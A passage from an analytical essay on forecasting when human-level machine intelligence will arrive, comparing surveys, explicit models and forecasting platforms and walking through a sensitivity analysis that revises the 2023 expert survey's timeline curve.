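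| LEAP 2026 | What a broader panel knew in spring 2026 | Depends on whether panelists will agree that AGI exists |
| Explicit timeline model | Its authors' assumptions about computing, research and feedback | A few uncertain inputs can decide the date |
| Forecasting platform | News up to the latest forecasts | Forecasters give a date without a shared explanation |

Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, well before ESPAI's estimate of 2047. On the platform Metaculus, the predicted wait for AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even for questions that require robotics.

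An explicit model makes it easy to change one assumption and see how the result changes. It usually needs no separate adjustment for time compression, because it already includes faster research. But the result can shift sharply, as it did for Lifland and colleagues after METR's report.

Forecasting platforms need the least updating because forecasters can respond to news the same day. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across several methods. That is reasonable up to a point, but forecasters on these platforms read the surveys and the models, so averaging all three counts some of the same opinions more than once.

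An old survey's date and wording are known, which makes it easier to tell what evidence is missing. A recent survey or forecasting platform is a better starting point for a forecast to act on now, as long as it has a question about the right event.

### A worked revision

The example below starts from the 2023 HLMI curve, which Adamczewski summarizes as 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. It treats the start of 2027 as the present, assumes that 10% of the curve's probability falls before then, and assumes a constant hazard rate between known points. The other inputs are judgments chosen to show how the method works.

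The revision leaves out the base rate because the respondents knew how long the field had been trying. It also leaves out the likelihood ratio because the correction for late forecasts uses the same kind of evidence. That correction shortens every wait by 10%. It is based only on progress before October 2025 so that it doesn't count the acceleration at Anthropic.

The last step combines scenarios with time compression. There is a 50% chance of a lasting speedup in research across the field. In that case, research becomes four times as fast in two years, but half of the remaining work can't speed up.

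| After this step | HLMI by 2037 | By 2047 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey as published | 33% | 50% | 2047 |
| Remove the years that have passed | 25% | 44% | 2054 |
| Shorten waits by 10% | 28% | 46% | 2051 |
| Add the chance of a lasting speed-up | 33% | 51% | 2046 |

The curve ends up almost where it started, but this is a coincidence, and other reasonable inputs would move it further. The next table changes one judgment at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values.

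| Judgment | Middle value | Range | HLMI by 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in waits to correct for late forecasts | 10% | 0% to 20% | 30% to 36% |
| Chance of a lasting speed-up | 50% | 20% to 80% | 30% to 36% |
| Speed of research if that happens | 4 times | 2 to 10 times | 31% to 35% |
| Share of work that can't speed up | 50% | 75% to 25% | 30% to 37% |
| Delay before research speeds up | 2 years | 3 years to 1 year | 32% to 34% |

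Each judgment changes the result only a little, but their combined effect is large. With every input at the cautious end of its range, the chance of HLMI by 2037 is 26%, and it reaches 50% in 2053. With every input at the bold end, the chance by 2037 is 51%, and it reaches 50% in 2036.

Even the bold version gives only a 70% chance that machine intelligence arrives by 2047, because many respondents expect such a long wait that their dates stay decades away even if research goes several times faster. An analyst who thinks recent progress shows that these respondents are wrong should give their forecasts less weight, using a likelihood ratio instead of the 10% correction.

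The choice of question matters more than any one of these judgments. The full automation curve from the same survey doesn't reach 20% until 2051, so an analyst who started from that curve would get a much later date from the same five inputs.
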